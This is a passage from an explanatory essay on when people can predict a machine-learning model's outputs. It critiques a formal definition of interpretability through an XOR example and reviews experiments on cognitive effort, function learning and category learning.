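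By the August 2025 definition, the model is partly interpretable to her, since she is right about three of the four rows. If both switches are on in only one case in a hundred, she will be right 99% of the time and may attribute the exceptions to noise. Her failure still matters if those exceptions are the cases she cares about.

### Representing, identifying and computing a model

The researcher's success is less impressive than it looks because her four numbers can fit any table of probabilities for two yes-or-no inputs, a point Barbiero and colleagues don't discuss. The only exceptions are tables containing a probability of exactly 0 or 1, where the log-odds are infinite. The constant sets the row with both inputs off, and the weights for a and b set the rows with one input on. The extra term then sets the last row without changing the others.

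So the researcher can't infer anything about the fourth row from the first three, and has to look at it to learn the output. A weight of −8 on the extra term gives 0.12, a weight of −6 gives 0.5, and a weight of 0 gives the student's answer of 0.998. All of these weights fit the first three rows equally well.

The student can predict the fourth row from the other three, and she would be right if the model were linear in the log-odds. For example, both hypothesis spaces include a model with log-odds of 4a + 4b − 2. After seeing three rows of this model, the student correctly predicts 0.998 for the fourth, while the researcher still needs more data. The assumption of linearity misleads the student about XOR, but she needs it to predict any row she hasn't seen.

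This difference grows quickly with the number of inputs. With ten yes-or-no inputs, a linear formula for the log-odds has 11 unknown numbers, and 11 well-chosen rows are enough to find them. Adding a term for every pair of inputs raises the count to 56. If a person's hypothesis space contains every possible table, there are 1,024 unknowns, and without other information the person must see all 1,024 rows. If a developer widens the assumed hypothesis space until it is sure to contain the model, she ends up with the full table that Barbiero and colleagues set out to avoid.

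These counts assume that the person sees probabilities. If each run gives her only a 0 or a 1, she has to repeat every row many times. After 100 runs of one row in the XOR example, her estimate of its probability would still typically be off by about 3 percentage points.

A person can simulate a model only if she can represent it, identify it, and compute its output for a given input. She can represent the model if her hypothesis space contains it, and she identifies it by picking it out from everything else in that space. Structural invariance addresses whether she can represent the model but not whether she can identify it.

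The gap appeared as the definition changed. In February 2025, Barbiero and colleagues required the user to predict the system's outputs accurately, which she can't do unless she has identified the system. The August 2025 version compared the model with a function that represented how the user makes inferences. The 2026 version requires only that her hypothesis space contain a suitable mental model. It then concludes that a user whose space is compatible with the model can predict the model's results. That conclusion needs an argument, because the correct answer may be among those she could consider without her knowing which one it is.

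The best reply is probably that developers can publish the formula. The researcher can then read the −8 off the page and doesn't have to work to identify it. This works well for a scorecard that fits on an index card. But *Position* labels the model "unknown" in the diagram that introduces inference equivariance, and borrowers often don't get to see their lender's formula.

Publishing would also help the student, which is awkward for the theory. With the four-row table, she can look up the row where both switches are on, no matter which kinds of relationship she can imagine, so a model this small doesn't need to match her hypothesis space. If her space now includes lookup tables, then the claim that she can think only in linear terms was false to begin with.

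A user can represent and identify the right rule but still fail to compute what it predicts. Suppose a bank approves an application whenever its six-digit reference number is prime. Anyone who remembers prime numbers from school can represent this rule, and one sentence is enough to identify it. But an applicant may need as many as 168 divisions to apply it to her own reference number.

A defender could respond that a hypothesis space should contain only models that the person can run mentally. *The Standard Interpretable Model* moves in this direction by restricting the space to functions that the user can tractably reason about. Its example of an excluded function is a rule with a thousand conditions, which is well defined but of no use to anyone. The restriction makes limits on mental effort part of the definition, but it doesn't help the researcher with her fourth row.

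Separating these steps also makes the case for simple structure look stronger than Barbiero and colleagues allow. With three yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, there are 256 possible rules, and only 20 of them never switch from yes to no when an input is turned on. With four inputs, only 168 of 65,536 rules are monotone in this way. A person who knows that a model is monotone, and can use that fact, has far fewer candidates to rule out. A structural property can therefore reduce the number of examples a person needs, even if nobody chose it to suit a particular user. Barbiero and colleagues come close to this point when they describe sparsity as a means to information invariance, since a model with fewer inputs has a shorter table for every user.

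### How the user's vocabulary changes the answer

The student's failure with XOR also depends on which concepts she has. Give her one more, "different", and let d be 1 when exactly one switch is on and 0 when the switches agree. The rule becomes

log-odds of a 1 = 4d − 2

which is linear. She can now represent the model without changing how she thinks, and she can identify it from two observations, one where the switches agree and one where they differ. The concept isn't exotic, either. Anyone who has lived with a light switch at each end of a staircase has met this rule.

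The other conditions allow this translation. The concept d keeps all the information about the switches that matters for the output, and the student can easily agree with the model about when two switches differ. So the model lies outside her hypothesis space only if we have already fixed the vocabulary as "a is on" and "b is on", a choice the example doesn't mention.

If a model is too complicated for its users, developers can look for better concepts instead of a simpler formula. They should expect this to make another part of the task harder, as Lipton warned about linear models with heavily engineered inputs. It is easy to see whether two switches differ. If the concept were "the applicant's spending has become erratic", the final formula might be linear and very short, but most of the work of predicting its output would be deciding whether the concept applied.

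### Who decides what the user can think

*Position* defines each user's hypothesis space by a set of structural properties that "are assumed to be given". The student and the researcher are invented, so their limits can be chosen to suit the example. This is fine for illustrating the definition, but a developer who wants to apply it to an actual loan applicant or doctor has no procedure for finding out what that person can consider.

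The view also risks being circular. If the only evidence about a person's hypothesis space is which models she predicts correctly, no result could show the view to be wrong, because any failure could be explained by saying that the model lay outside her space.

The theory is testable only if someone first establishes the user's hypothesis space. An experimenter could show a person three rows from each of several two-switch systems and record what she expects in the fourth. If she consistently adds the two switches' effects, the theory implies that she will wrongly expect something near 0.998 on XOR. Psychologists have studied which relationships people expect before seeing any data, but Barbiero and colleagues don't use that work to specify their user's hypothesis space.

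*The Standard Interpretable Model* proposes that once someone has fixed the premises about a user, whether a model satisfies them is a mathematical question that needs no user study. User studies are the right way to decide which premises to adopt and to test any claim that a human can correctly predict a model on unseen inputs, because both are questions about people. This division seems sensible, but the paper's own experiments address only the mathematical question, testing models and not people.

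Those experiments show what can go wrong when the user is only hypothetical. Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models that choose the next token (a word or part of a word) using 623 labelled concepts. They count the hypothesis-space condition as satisfied because the step from concepts to tokens is linear. Even in the version that relies on the concepts alone, a person predicting the next token by hand would have to compare 2,000 weighted sums, one for each token in the vocabulary, with up to 623 concepts in each. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that about 500 relevant concepts are difficult for a human to inspect directly. It is hard to identify a user whose hypothesis space this linear step would match.

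### Objections that the authors answer

Kevin Murphy, who wrote a widely used series of machine-learning textbooks, wrote in 2023 that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will have one. Many researchers agree because they think what counts as interpretable depends on the user and the task. Barbiero and colleagues reply that the lack of a formal basis has left the field with long lists of desirable properties and much ambiguity. They also say their definition already allows for differences between people, because inference equivariance, concept closure and structural invariance all refer to a particular human.

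This is a decent answer to the charge that mathematics can't accommodate users. But Murphy could accept all of it and still point out that the definition leaves the user unspecified. Barbiero and colleagues more or less say this in the later paper, which describes their framework as a template. Different premises about the user produce different theories of interpretability, much as different postulates produce different geometries. Only the template is universal, so two developers who disagree about their users can both apply it correctly and reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

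They also consider the worry that the mathematics will put off the researchers who are supposed to use it. Much of the paper relies on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics about objects and the maps between them. They accept that rigour makes the work less accessible, but answer that each condition has an intuitive version that people can grasp through examples. For instance, readers can follow the example of the student and the researcher, and find the trouble with it, without any category theory.

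A more serious objection is that the four symmetries may not be enough. For example, researchers have no agreed formal definition of "simple", so nobody can yet show that the symmetries capture it. The field is also young, and researchers may discover further properties that the symmetries miss. Barbiero and colleagues reply that they designed the symmetries to cover the properties already being discussed, and that others can refine them or add new ones. This makes the framework flexible, but it also means a counterexample would be more likely to lead to a fifth symmetry than to a retraction.

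*The Standard Interpretable Model* lists three symmetries and leaves open whether more are necessary. The list no longer includes inference equivariance, the condition that mentioned the person's predictions. The paper now holds that matching the user's hypothesis space captures simulatability, a claim that depends entirely on whether having a model in one's hypothesis space makes one able to predict it.

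## The view that mental effort sets the limit

In the 1980s, researchers had programs learn decision trees for chess endgames, but the trees were so complex that chess experts found them hard to understand, as Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) recount in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*. The experts knew chess, and a decision tree is only a series of yes-or-no questions, so the difficulty didn't come from an unfamiliar type of model. On the effort view, difficulty depends on how much a person has to search, remember and calculate to get the output, whatever the type of model. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) calls this kind of simplicity cognitive rather than computational.

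### Michie's criterion

Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, proposed in 1988 that researchers judge a learning program partly by what it does for people. By his definitions, a weak learner predicts better as it sees more data. A strong learner also writes out what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches it to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied the data alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that this makes explanation an empirical question, because researchers have to check whether people can use what they learned.

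Ai and colleagues measure the effect of an explanation by comparing two groups on new cases:

explanatory effect = accuracy after studying the explanation − accuracy after studying examples alone

If the program is always right, answering correctly is the same as predicting its output, so the measure is a forward simulation score with the baseline already subtracted. When the program makes mistakes, the correct answer sometimes differs from its output, and Michie's criterion scores people on the correct answer.

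The difference can also be negative, meaning that a person does worse after a correct explanation than she would have by working from examples. Ai and colleagues set out to predict when this happens.

### The cognitive window

Michie had also described a "human window", a class of programs whose demands on storage and computation suit people. Ai and colleagues turned this idea into two conditions, which they call the cognitive window. The theory must come from a space small enough for a person to search while learning it, and applying it must take less work than solving the problem without it.

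For the search condition, they assume that people learn rules much as their own program does, by trying out candidates. The program writes each rule by choosing a template and filling in its slots. The template "P holds if Q and R hold", for example, has one slot for the conclusion and two for the conditions. If there are m templates with at most j conditions each, and p concepts that can go in the slots, there are at most m × p^(1 + j) ways to write one rule. For n rules, this gives

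B(P, H) = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

Here P is the learned program, H is a group of people, and n is the largest number of P's rules that everyone in the group can comprehend. B(P, H) is therefore the largest space that the group can search. Ai and colleagues predict that explaining a theory from a larger space will do harm.

Their main experiment had four templates, two conditions per template and two concepts, so each rule could take 4 × 2³ = 32 forms. A theory therefore has 1,024 possible versions if it has two rules, about a million if it has four, and about 34 billion if it has seven.

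On this view, someone who has been given a rule in a long explanation still has to search for it, because the explanation doesn't go straight into memory. The learner has to rebuild the rule from whatever she took in, and if she rebuilds only part of it, she may act on that part.

For the cost condition, Ai and colleagues count the symbols a person has to process. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10, one for each of the nine cells and one for the board itself. Asking which position a player can move to takes 12 symbols, because the question contains a board, the name of the relation and an unknown. The answer contains two boards and takes 21, and confirming it adds 1, so finding one legal move takes 34.

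They compare this mental effort with the effort required by a solution built from the fewest basic concepts, which stands for what a person could do without help. If the explained theory takes at least as much effort, they predict no benefit. The count is crude because it gives equal weight to a cell that a player takes in at a glance and one she has to think about. But it distinguishes a rule that saves work from one that merely describes it.

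### Three rules for an island game

Ai and colleagues first tried teaching noughts and crosses to undergraduates in London, pupils at a German middle school and online workers, and found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the pupils seemed overwhelmed by the information. So the researchers disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming territories. The nine territories are spread over three islands, and each is marked with one or more resources. A player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three with the same resource. The winning combinations match the lines in noughts and crosses but are much harder to see.

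The program learned a rule for each of three kinds of position: those the first player can win in one, two or three of her own moves. The rules use the concept of a pair, where a player holds two territories of a winning combination and the third is still free. A player can find a two-move win by counting pairs, which takes much less work than imagining each reply her opponent could make and checking that she can still win. If she has two pairs and her opponent has none, the opponent can't win at once and can block only one of hers.

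Of 90 online participants, Ai and colleagues analysed 58 whose initial scores were close to the average, 29 in each of two groups. Everyone chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then took a test on rotated and flipped versions of the first 15. During training, both groups found out which of two moves was correct. One group also saw text and pictures explaining why the right move worked and the wrong one didn't.

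| Moves needed to win | Rule in the explanation | Small enough to learn? | Cheaper than playing without pairs? | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Complete a winning combination | Yes | No | None found |
| Two | Move so that you have two pairs and your opponent has none | Yes | Yes | Helped (p = 0.028) |
| Three | Make one pair, so that once your opponent blocks it you can win in two | No | Yes | Harmed (p = 0.005) |

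Players who saw the three-move rule explained got worse at three-move positions, even though the rule was correct and took less effort to apply than working through the game without pairs. The full rule takes seven of the program's rules to write out. When Ai and colleagues asked a different subsample of 30 online participants, and a small group of students, to describe their strategy in these positions, none of them described it well, whether or not they had seen the explanations.

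These results fit the cognitive window, but they hardly test the formula. Ai and colleagues estimated n from participants' written descriptions in the same experiment. The online participants rarely described more than two parts of the three-move rule, and the students rarely described more than four. Since the two-move rule has two parts and the three-move rule has seven, any limit from two to six would have given the same predictions. The student group adds little evidence, because only nine students were in the main comparison and only two of them had trained without explanations. The experiment is better evidence that a correct explanation can do harm than that the harm begins at a particular size.

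### Teaching the parts first

If the size of the search matters, teaching part of the theory first should help by making the search smaller. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* with merge sort, a method that puts a list in order by repeatedly merging shorter lists that are already in order. A learner who already knows how to merge needs three more rules to sort, while one who doesn't needs five. She also has more concepts to choose from, eight instead of six, but by the formula for B, with the two templates used here, she still has only about a billion candidates to search instead of 15 trillion.

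Ai and colleagues asked participants to sort pictures of fruit by hidden weight, using a balance to compare two at a time. They recruited 124 people online and analysed 79 with middling scores on a reasoning test, in four groups of about 20. Two groups learned merging before sorting and two learned sorting first, and one group in each pair also received explanations of merging. The groups that learned merging first were better at sorting in the final test (F = 10.4, p = 0.001), but the explanations had no significant effect on scores for either task.

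Ai and colleagues had predicted that the explanations wouldn't improve merging, because the explained procedure contained no shortcut. The result matched this prediction, though a study of this size could easily miss a modest benefit. Recency could also explain the effect of order, and Ai and colleagues acknowledge that it may have played a part. Every group took the sorting test last, so those who learned merging first had just practised sorting, while the others had worked on merging between practising sorting and being tested on it.

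The participants' methods are harder to explain by recency. Among the 20 people who learned merging first and saw no explanations, two used something like merge sort while practising, and nine did so in the test. Nobody had shown them the method, and they seem to have worked it out from what they knew about merging.

Later, the group had language models write the explanations. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught people to find a faulty component in a circuit by choosing the test that splits the remaining suspects most evenly. Explanations by models from early 2025 gave people no advantage over learning alone. Short explanations by experts helped only people who had started out stronger. Language models acting as judges had preferred the machine-written explanations to hand-made templates from the earlier studies, which they said lacked context and depth.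 More context gives a learner more to read and remember, so it isn't surprising that the judges' ratings didn't predict what people learned.

### What slows people down

In all these experiments, people had to remember a theory. An applicant with a printed scorecard doesn't have to, and her main burden is the time it takes to use it. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured this burden in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, using decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. A reader finds the rule that fits the case and reads off its output.

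To stop people from relying on what they already knew, Lage and colleagues wrote decision sets about which meals or medicines would suit imaginary aliens. Participants predicted a suitable item, checked one that the system had recommended, or said whether a change in the alien's circumstances would make a difference. There were six experiments, because the researchers varied each of three things once with meals and once with medicines:

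- Length: the set had two, five or ten lines, and each line had two or five terms in its output.
- New concepts: the set relied on one, three or five combinations of conditions, either defined under a name of their own or written out wherever they applied.
- Repetition: each condition appeared between two and five times.

Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people for each experiment, 900 in all, but analysed only 367. They dropped nearly all the others for failing practice questions, so the results describe people who could already do the task reasonably well.

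New concepts slowed people down the most. Each one added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, so going from one to five added more than 20 seconds. Each extra line added about one second and each extra output term about two. These effects were clearer for medicines than for meals. Repetition had no significant effect. Questions about a change took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simple predictions, and people got more of them wrong.

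None of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. The longest decision set had only ten lines, so people might still make more errors on longer ones, even with unlimited time. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and set no time limit, so people could make up for a harder set by taking longer. In pilot studies, people were much less accurate when asked to answer quickly or within a time limit. The researchers therefore expect the same complexity to cause errors when people have less time.

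Another result seems to conflict with the idea that good concepts save effort. People reading decision sets were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a combination of conditions was written out in each line than when it had a name and a separate definition. But in the Island Game, the concept of a pair seems to have helped. The difference is probably that counting pairs replaced a search through the opponent's replies, while the names in the decision sets replaced only some text. Players also learned the concept of a pair once and used it throughout, whereas the names changed from one question to the next, so readers had to look each one up and could not learn it.

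### Sparse explanations under time pressure

In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when people have less mental capacity. They first replaced people with small decision trees, which learned to predict a model's output from an input and an explanation. The explanation gave a weight for each measurement in the input, so using it meant computing a weighted sum. Some simulated users received the whole sum, while those with limited mental capacity received only the part from the two largest weights.

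Suppose the weights are −1.0, −0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the measurements are 0.2, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and a positive total means "healthy". The full sum is 0.70, so the right prediction is "healthy". Someone who uses only the two weights largest in magnitude gets −0.29 and predicts "sick". If the explanation had been sparse, with all but one or two weights set to zero, ignoring the rest would not have changed her total.

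Nofshin and colleagues later tested one of their simulations with people. That simulation used a model that a sparse explanation could describe accurately. Simulated users with an unlimited budget did equally well with sparse explanations and with longer, equally faithful ones, while those with a limited budget did best with sparse ones. This result follows almost directly from how the researchers defined the limited budget, so the test with people matters more.

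In that test, participants judged whether aliens were healthy or sick in 30 cases, some of them against a timer. Across all its tasks, the study recruited 287 people, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks, and a typical condition had only ten. Among all participants under time pressure, no type of explanation did significantly better than another. Nofshin and colleagues report that sparse explanations beat the longer faithful ones (p < 0.01), but apparently only among the better-scoring half of each group. This comparison is weak evidence, because selecting people by their final scores removes many whom an explanation didn't help. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that time pressure could explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether short explanations improve forward simulation, which is plausible but not settled by their data.

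### When a model of the right kind is too long

The two-move and three-move rules of the Island Game show how the effort view differs from the previous one. The program built both rules from the same templates and two concepts, moves and pairs, which the players had just learned. Structural invariance requires only that a model have the kind of structure its user can consider, so it gives no reason to expect that explaining one rule would help players and explaining the other would harm them. The ten-line decision sets likewise had the same form as the two-line ones, but took longer to use.

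A weighted sum can have the same problem. An accountant with a 40-input linear formula in front of her still has to do 40 multiplications and 40 additions, including the constant, to get one output. If she gets each step right 99% of the time, she will complete all 80 without a mistake only about 45% of the time.

Counting a model's operations like this leaves out what the person already knows, which also affects the effort. Taking that knowledge into account brings back part of the view that the effort account was meant to replace. When Ai and colleagues calculate the effort a rule takes, they treat counting pairs as one step, however much work it involves. An experienced player may see the pairs at a glance, while a beginner has to check up to eight winning combinations for each side. The same rule could therefore save the experienced player work but create more for the beginner.

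The same complication applies to the limit of about seven items that Rudin cites, which the psychologist George Miller made famous. An item can be a group of things that a person has learned to treat as one. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are three items to someone who knows the American security agencies and nine to someone who doesn't.

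## Which relationships people expect and learn most easily

Barbiero and colleagues leave the developer to specify which relationships a user can consider. Psychologists have been measuring part of this since the 1960s by giving people unfamiliar relationships and recording their first guesses, which relationships they learn quickly and which they struggle with.

### Learning a relationship from examples

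In a typical function-learning experiment, a participant sees a bar representing the input, draws a second bar to predict the output, and then sees a third bar with the correct length. After up to several hundred rounds, she takes a test without feedback, where some inputs lie between those she trained on (interpolation) and others lie outside their range (extrapolation). This is essentially forward simulation, with a hidden function in place of the model. Researchers score predictions by their average distance from the correct answers, because someone who says 78 when the answer is 79 is wrong but has clearly learned something.

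In *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs by Humans*, Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues reviewed the experiments that used a single input and tentatively ranked functions from easiest to hardest to learn: rising straight lines, other rising functions, falling functions, functions that change direction (such as a U-shape), and waves that go up and down repeatedly. Rising and falling functions were compared only using straight lines, and only one experiment supports placing waves last, though it found a large difference. Even a U-shape was easier to learn than the same inputs and outputs paired at random.

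Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues write in a later paper, *Assessing the Perceived Predictability of Functions*, that non-monotonic functions are easier to learn, and cite a 1974 paper by Brehmer. They almost certainly reversed the finding by mistake, since Busemeyer and colleagues cite the same Brehmer paper, along with eight others, as evidence that monotonic functions are easier.

*A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) lists people's average errors in several of these experiments. In one, the error was 0.18 for a straight line, 0.28 for a quadratic (a U-shape or its mirror image) and 0.68 for a wave. In another, which used only rising functions, the error went from 0.15 for a line to 0.39 for an S-shaped curve. Errors from different experiments aren't strictly comparable, but people can clearly have trouble with a function that never changes direction.

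People predict almost as well between the training points as on them. Beyond the training points, their predictions usually go in the right direction but stay too close to a straight line. After training on a quadratic, their predictions fall, on average, between the true curve and a line through the nearest training points. The lender's curved rule from earlier deducts 60 points for a first late payment and 10 more for a second. An applicant who has seen only the results for zero and one late payments might expect to lose 120 points for two, when she would lose 70.

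Whether straight lines are easier to learn also depends on the scale. Busemeyer and colleagues mention an experiment by Koh and Meyer in which lines were easier only when the researchers measured the quantities on a logarithmic scale. A rule like y = x², where doubling the input always quadruples the output, is a straight line when both quantities are on a logarithmic scale. So some people may find constant ratios as natural as constant differences. A developer who makes a model linear in dollars or percentage points may have chosen the wrong scale for them.

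### What people expect before they see any data

People's first guesses show what they expect more directly than their speed of learning does. When people start training on an S-shaped function with a neutral description, their early answers follow a straight line more closely than the S. Their answers begin to show the curve only with practice.

Descriptions that suggest a relationship change what people expect. If the experimenter calls the input "price" and the output "quality", people expect quality to rise with price. They do worse if it falls, though they still learn the relationship eventually. Similarly, a borrower probably expects a higher debt ratio to lower her score, because she is already familiar with debt.

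In 2007, Michael Kalish and colleagues showed that a method called iterated learning can reveal such expectations. The first person learns a function from examples and takes a test. Her answers, including any mistakes, become the examples for the second person, and so on. If everyone has the same expectations, the original function should gradually disappear from the answers, leaving only those expectations.

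This can be made precise for learners who follow Bayes' rule, which combines how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand with how well it explains the data. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, a rising line and a falling one, and everyone gives the rising line a 90% chance beforehand. Each person passes on one noisy message, which points to the correct hypothesis 80% of the time. The next person uses the message to update the probability of each hypothesis, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the first message comes from a falling line, the first learner picks "rising" 75% of the time and the second 87%. From the third learner on, the figure stays at 90%, the same probability everyone started with, even though the true line was falling.

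Kalish and colleagues ran 32 chains of nine students each. Each student learned how the width of one bar determined the height of another from 50 examples. Eight chains began with a rising line, eight with a falling line, eight with a U-shaped function and eight with random pairs. By the end, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on a rising line, including 20 of the 24 that hadn't started with one. Three had settled on a falling line and one hadn't settled.

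The result comes from one kind of task. People may expect a wide bar to go with a tall one, and the same students might have drifted toward a different relationship if the inputs had been called "price" or "debt". The result also shows only where chains end up. A single person who sees good examples of a falling line can learn it, and in all eight chains that began with a falling line, at least one student passed it on.

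### Prior weights instead of a fixed list

Lucas and colleagues built a model of a learner who starts with different degrees of belief in four families of functions:

| Family | Prior weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Rising straight line | 8 | 87.8% |
| Falling straight line | 1 | 11.0% |
| Quadratic | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| Other smooth curve | 0.01 | 0.1% |

For any two families, the learner then updates like this:

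odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data under the first family ÷ probability under the second)

A quadratic starts out 80 times less likely than a rising line. If the examples are 400 times more probable under a quadratic than under a rising line, the learner ends up favouring the quadratic by 5 to 1. Any other smooth curve starts out 800 times less likely than a rising line, so if the examples were 400 times more probable under that curve, the learner would still favour the line by 2 to 1.

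This differs from the hypothesis space in *Position*, where the student either can consider a relationship or can't. In the experiments, people eventually learn curves and even waves. If a person's hypothesis space includes everything she can learn, it is very large and most models meet the condition. An easy model then differs from a hard one in how much evidence she needs before she believes it. A developer who wanted to match a model to its users would have to ask how likely users think each structure is, as well as which structures they can represent.

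The exact weights are less certain than the general idea. Lucas and colleagues chose them with the known order of difficulty in mind and did not fit them to the results. Other choices do about as well. Across all the functions, the errors of the model with all four families correlated with people's at 0.89, while a version with only the "other smooth curve" family reached 0.93. On extrapolation from a quadratic, the four-family model did much worse, at 0.51 against 0.92 for the single-family version. It caught up (0.96) only when Lucas and colleagues let the learner suppose that different points came from different relationships. The experiments therefore support a strong leaning towards straight lines, but not the table's exact weights, such as a rising line being eight times as likely as a falling one.

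People can keep expecting a straight-line relationship despite a lot of contrary evidence. In *Memory, perceptual, and motor costs affect the strength of categorical encoding* (Cesanek, Flanagan and Wolpert, 2023), people stretched a virtual spring to hold up cylinders of different sizes. In two of the twelve conditions, with 20 people in each, the weight of four cylinders followed an S-curve as size increased. People kept responding along a straight line, even though this made them repeatedly wrong about some of the cylinders.

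A fifth cylinder, of medium size, was much too heavy for the pattern. When all the cylinders were the same colour and the other four fitted a straight line, people mostly kept treating the heavy one as if it fitted too. They averaged 89% on a scale where 0% means learning its true weight and 100% means treating it as an ordinary member of the group. Giving each cylinder its own colour lowered the average to 60%, while tripling how often the heavy one appeared made no clear difference. If a model has a few exceptions, making them look different may help people predict the model more than showing them often.

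### When the points stay in view

In most of these experiments, each example disappears before the next one appears. When a scatter plot keeps all the points in view, people can spot and continue quite complicated trends. In *Data Availability and Function Extrapolation*, León Villagrá, Preda and Lucas (2018) compared the two formats to find out whether people bring different expectations to them. They concluded that the difference in performance comes from whether the data remain available. A simulated learner with the same expectations but a limited memory could account for people's predictions on straight lines in both formats. But it was worse than people at functions that change direction, especially when there were few points. People seem to remember something about the overall shape that the simulation didn't capture.

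Some of people's apparent preference for straight lines may come from the mental effort of remembering the examples, since a line takes two numbers to store and a wave takes several.

People also expect some complicated shapes more than others. In *Probing the Compositionality of Intuitive Functions*, Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues tested whether people build these shapes by adding or multiplying simpler parts, namely a straight line, a smooth curve and a repeating wave. For example, ice-cream sales that go up every summer and also grow from year to year would be a line plus a wave. The researchers compared this method with two other ways of continuing a curve. One assumes only that nearby points have similar values. The other is flexible enough to imitate lines and waves but doesn't treat them as separate parts.

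In one experiment, 52 people saw the first part of a curve and chose among three possible continuations. When the curve was a combination of simple parts, they chose the continuation built from such parts 69% of the time, against 17% for the one from a more flexible model and 14% for the one based on nearby points. Another 65 people saw curves generated by the flexible model and, given two continuations, still chose the one built from simple parts 68% of the time. So people expect this structure even where it is absent, and someone who expects a seasonal pattern from a model that has none will predict that model's output wrongly.

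People's confidence follows the same preference. In another experiment by Schulz and colleagues, 50 people judged that they could predict curves built from simple parts better than other curves that were similar on several statistical measures. The longer account, *Compositional Inductive Biases in Function Learning*, adds that people also remembered such curves better. In the paper with the slip about monotonicity, 47 people rated scatter plots by how well they thought they could predict a new point. Smoothness raised their ratings more than noise lowered them (average correlations 0.36 and −0.24), and the number of points hardly mattered. People rated how predictable a function looked without having to make the predictions.

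People can also learn two different rules for the same quantities. Lucas and colleagues mention a study in which firefighters learned one relationship between wind speed, slope and the spread of a fire for ordinary forest fires, and another for fires that crews light on purpose to limit later damage. Their predictions depended on how the fire was labeled. An additive model leaves out this kind of interaction, but the label seems to have made it manageable for the firefighters.

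### Sorting items into categories

Research on how people learn to sort items into two groups gives much less reason than the evidence above to treat a linear model as a good default. In this research, a linear rule adds up points for an item's features and puts the item in one group if the total passes a cut-off. Psychologists call two groups linearly separable if some rule of this kind sorts every item correctly.

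In 1961, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins published experiments with eight items that varied in three two-valued features, such as size (big or small), color (black or white) and shape (triangle or square). Each category contained four of the items. There are 70 ways to choose the four, but only six types of rule, because rules with the same structure count as one type whichever features they use.

People were fastest to learn rules that use one feature, such as separating black things from white things. Exclusive-or rules on two features were the next easiest, for example putting black squares and white triangles in one category and white squares and black triangles in the other. Three types of rule that depend on all three features took longer, and the slowest to learn was the type in which changing any one feature always moves an item to the other category. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994)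 repeated part of the study, collected much more detailed data and found the same order.

One of the three types in the middle is "at least two of the following: black, triangular, small". It works like a scorecard, with one point for each feature and a cut-off of two. Of the 70 groupings, 14 are linearly separable: the six that use one feature and the eight of this type. People took longer to learn this type than exclusive or, which no scorecard for the same features can express, so linear separability doesn't predict the order of difficulty. The number of features a person has to attend to predicts it rather better, since the easiest rules use one feature, the next easiest use two, and the next use three.

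These comparisons don't isolate linearity, because the rules differ in other ways too. Medin and Schwanenflugel (1981), in *Linear separability in classification learning*, ran four experiments on whether linearly separable categories are easier to learn, and found no evidence that linear separability is a major constraint. The best-known experiment matched the linear and non-linear categories on how similar their items were to each other. *Linear separability and human category learning* points out that this experiment had a small sample and an unusual method, but a repeat of it again found no advantage for linear categories. Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2019), in *Revisiting the linear separability constraint*, returned to the question because it is hard to compare the two kinds of category without some other difference affecting the result.

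In one experiment, people learned a non-linear rule faster than a linear one. Bossens and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Linear and Non-Linear Visual Feature Learning in Rat and Humans*, used four shapes, each with a vertical bar in the middle and an arm on either side. Each arm was near the top or the bottom. In the linear task, the right answer depended on the position of one arm. In the non-linear task, it depended on whether the two arms were at the same height, which is again an exclusive-or rule. Students saw two shapes very briefly, chose one and found out whether they were right. They continued until they got more than 80% of the last 20 trials right, which took an average of 47 trials in the linear task and 24 in the non-linear one.

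Twelve rats tried the same tasks, six on each. All six on the linear task learned it, after about 20 daily sessions. None of the six on the non-linear task did better than guessing. So how easy the non-linear task is depends on the learner, and people found it easy because they could see whether a shape was symmetrical. Bossens and Op de Beeck also say that for a visual system that already detects symmetry, the non-linear task becomes a linear one. The same thing happened to the student in *Position* once she had the concept "different".

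They also describe an experiment by other researchers that put green-and-yellow discs and blue-and-red discs in one category, and blue-and-yellow and green-and-red discs in the other. The logic is the same as for the arms, but people have no ready-made concept that covers both green-and-yellow and blue-and-red. Participants found these categories difficult, though they eventually learned them.

In *Multitask learning over shared subspaces*, Menghi, Kacar and Penny (2021) found that linear rules were easier than non-linear ones. Their 80 participants looked at two pies, each with one to five of its six slices filled in, and predicted the weather or the result of a coin toss. Under one linear rule, heads was likely if the left pie had more filled slices than the right, while under one non-linear rule, sun was likely if both pies had the same number. People were right 73.5% of the time with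 linear rules and 58.9% with non-linear ones, though the best possible scores were about the same (93% and 95%).

But everyone did the non-linear task first, so they had already spent 250 trials looking at pies and pressing keys by the time they reached a linear one. Menghi and colleagues acknowledge that the order could explain the difference, and suggest an experiment in which each person learns only one task. Until someone runs that experiment, the result is weak evidence against the other studies.

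### Why the two kinds of experiment disagree

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because "linear" means something different in each kind of experiment. Experiments with a single continuous input test whether its effect is straight or curved. A yes-or-no feature can't have a curved effect, since it has only two values. The category experiments test whether the effects of several features add up or depend on each other. Someone could expect every quantity to have a straight-line effect without expecting the effects to add up.

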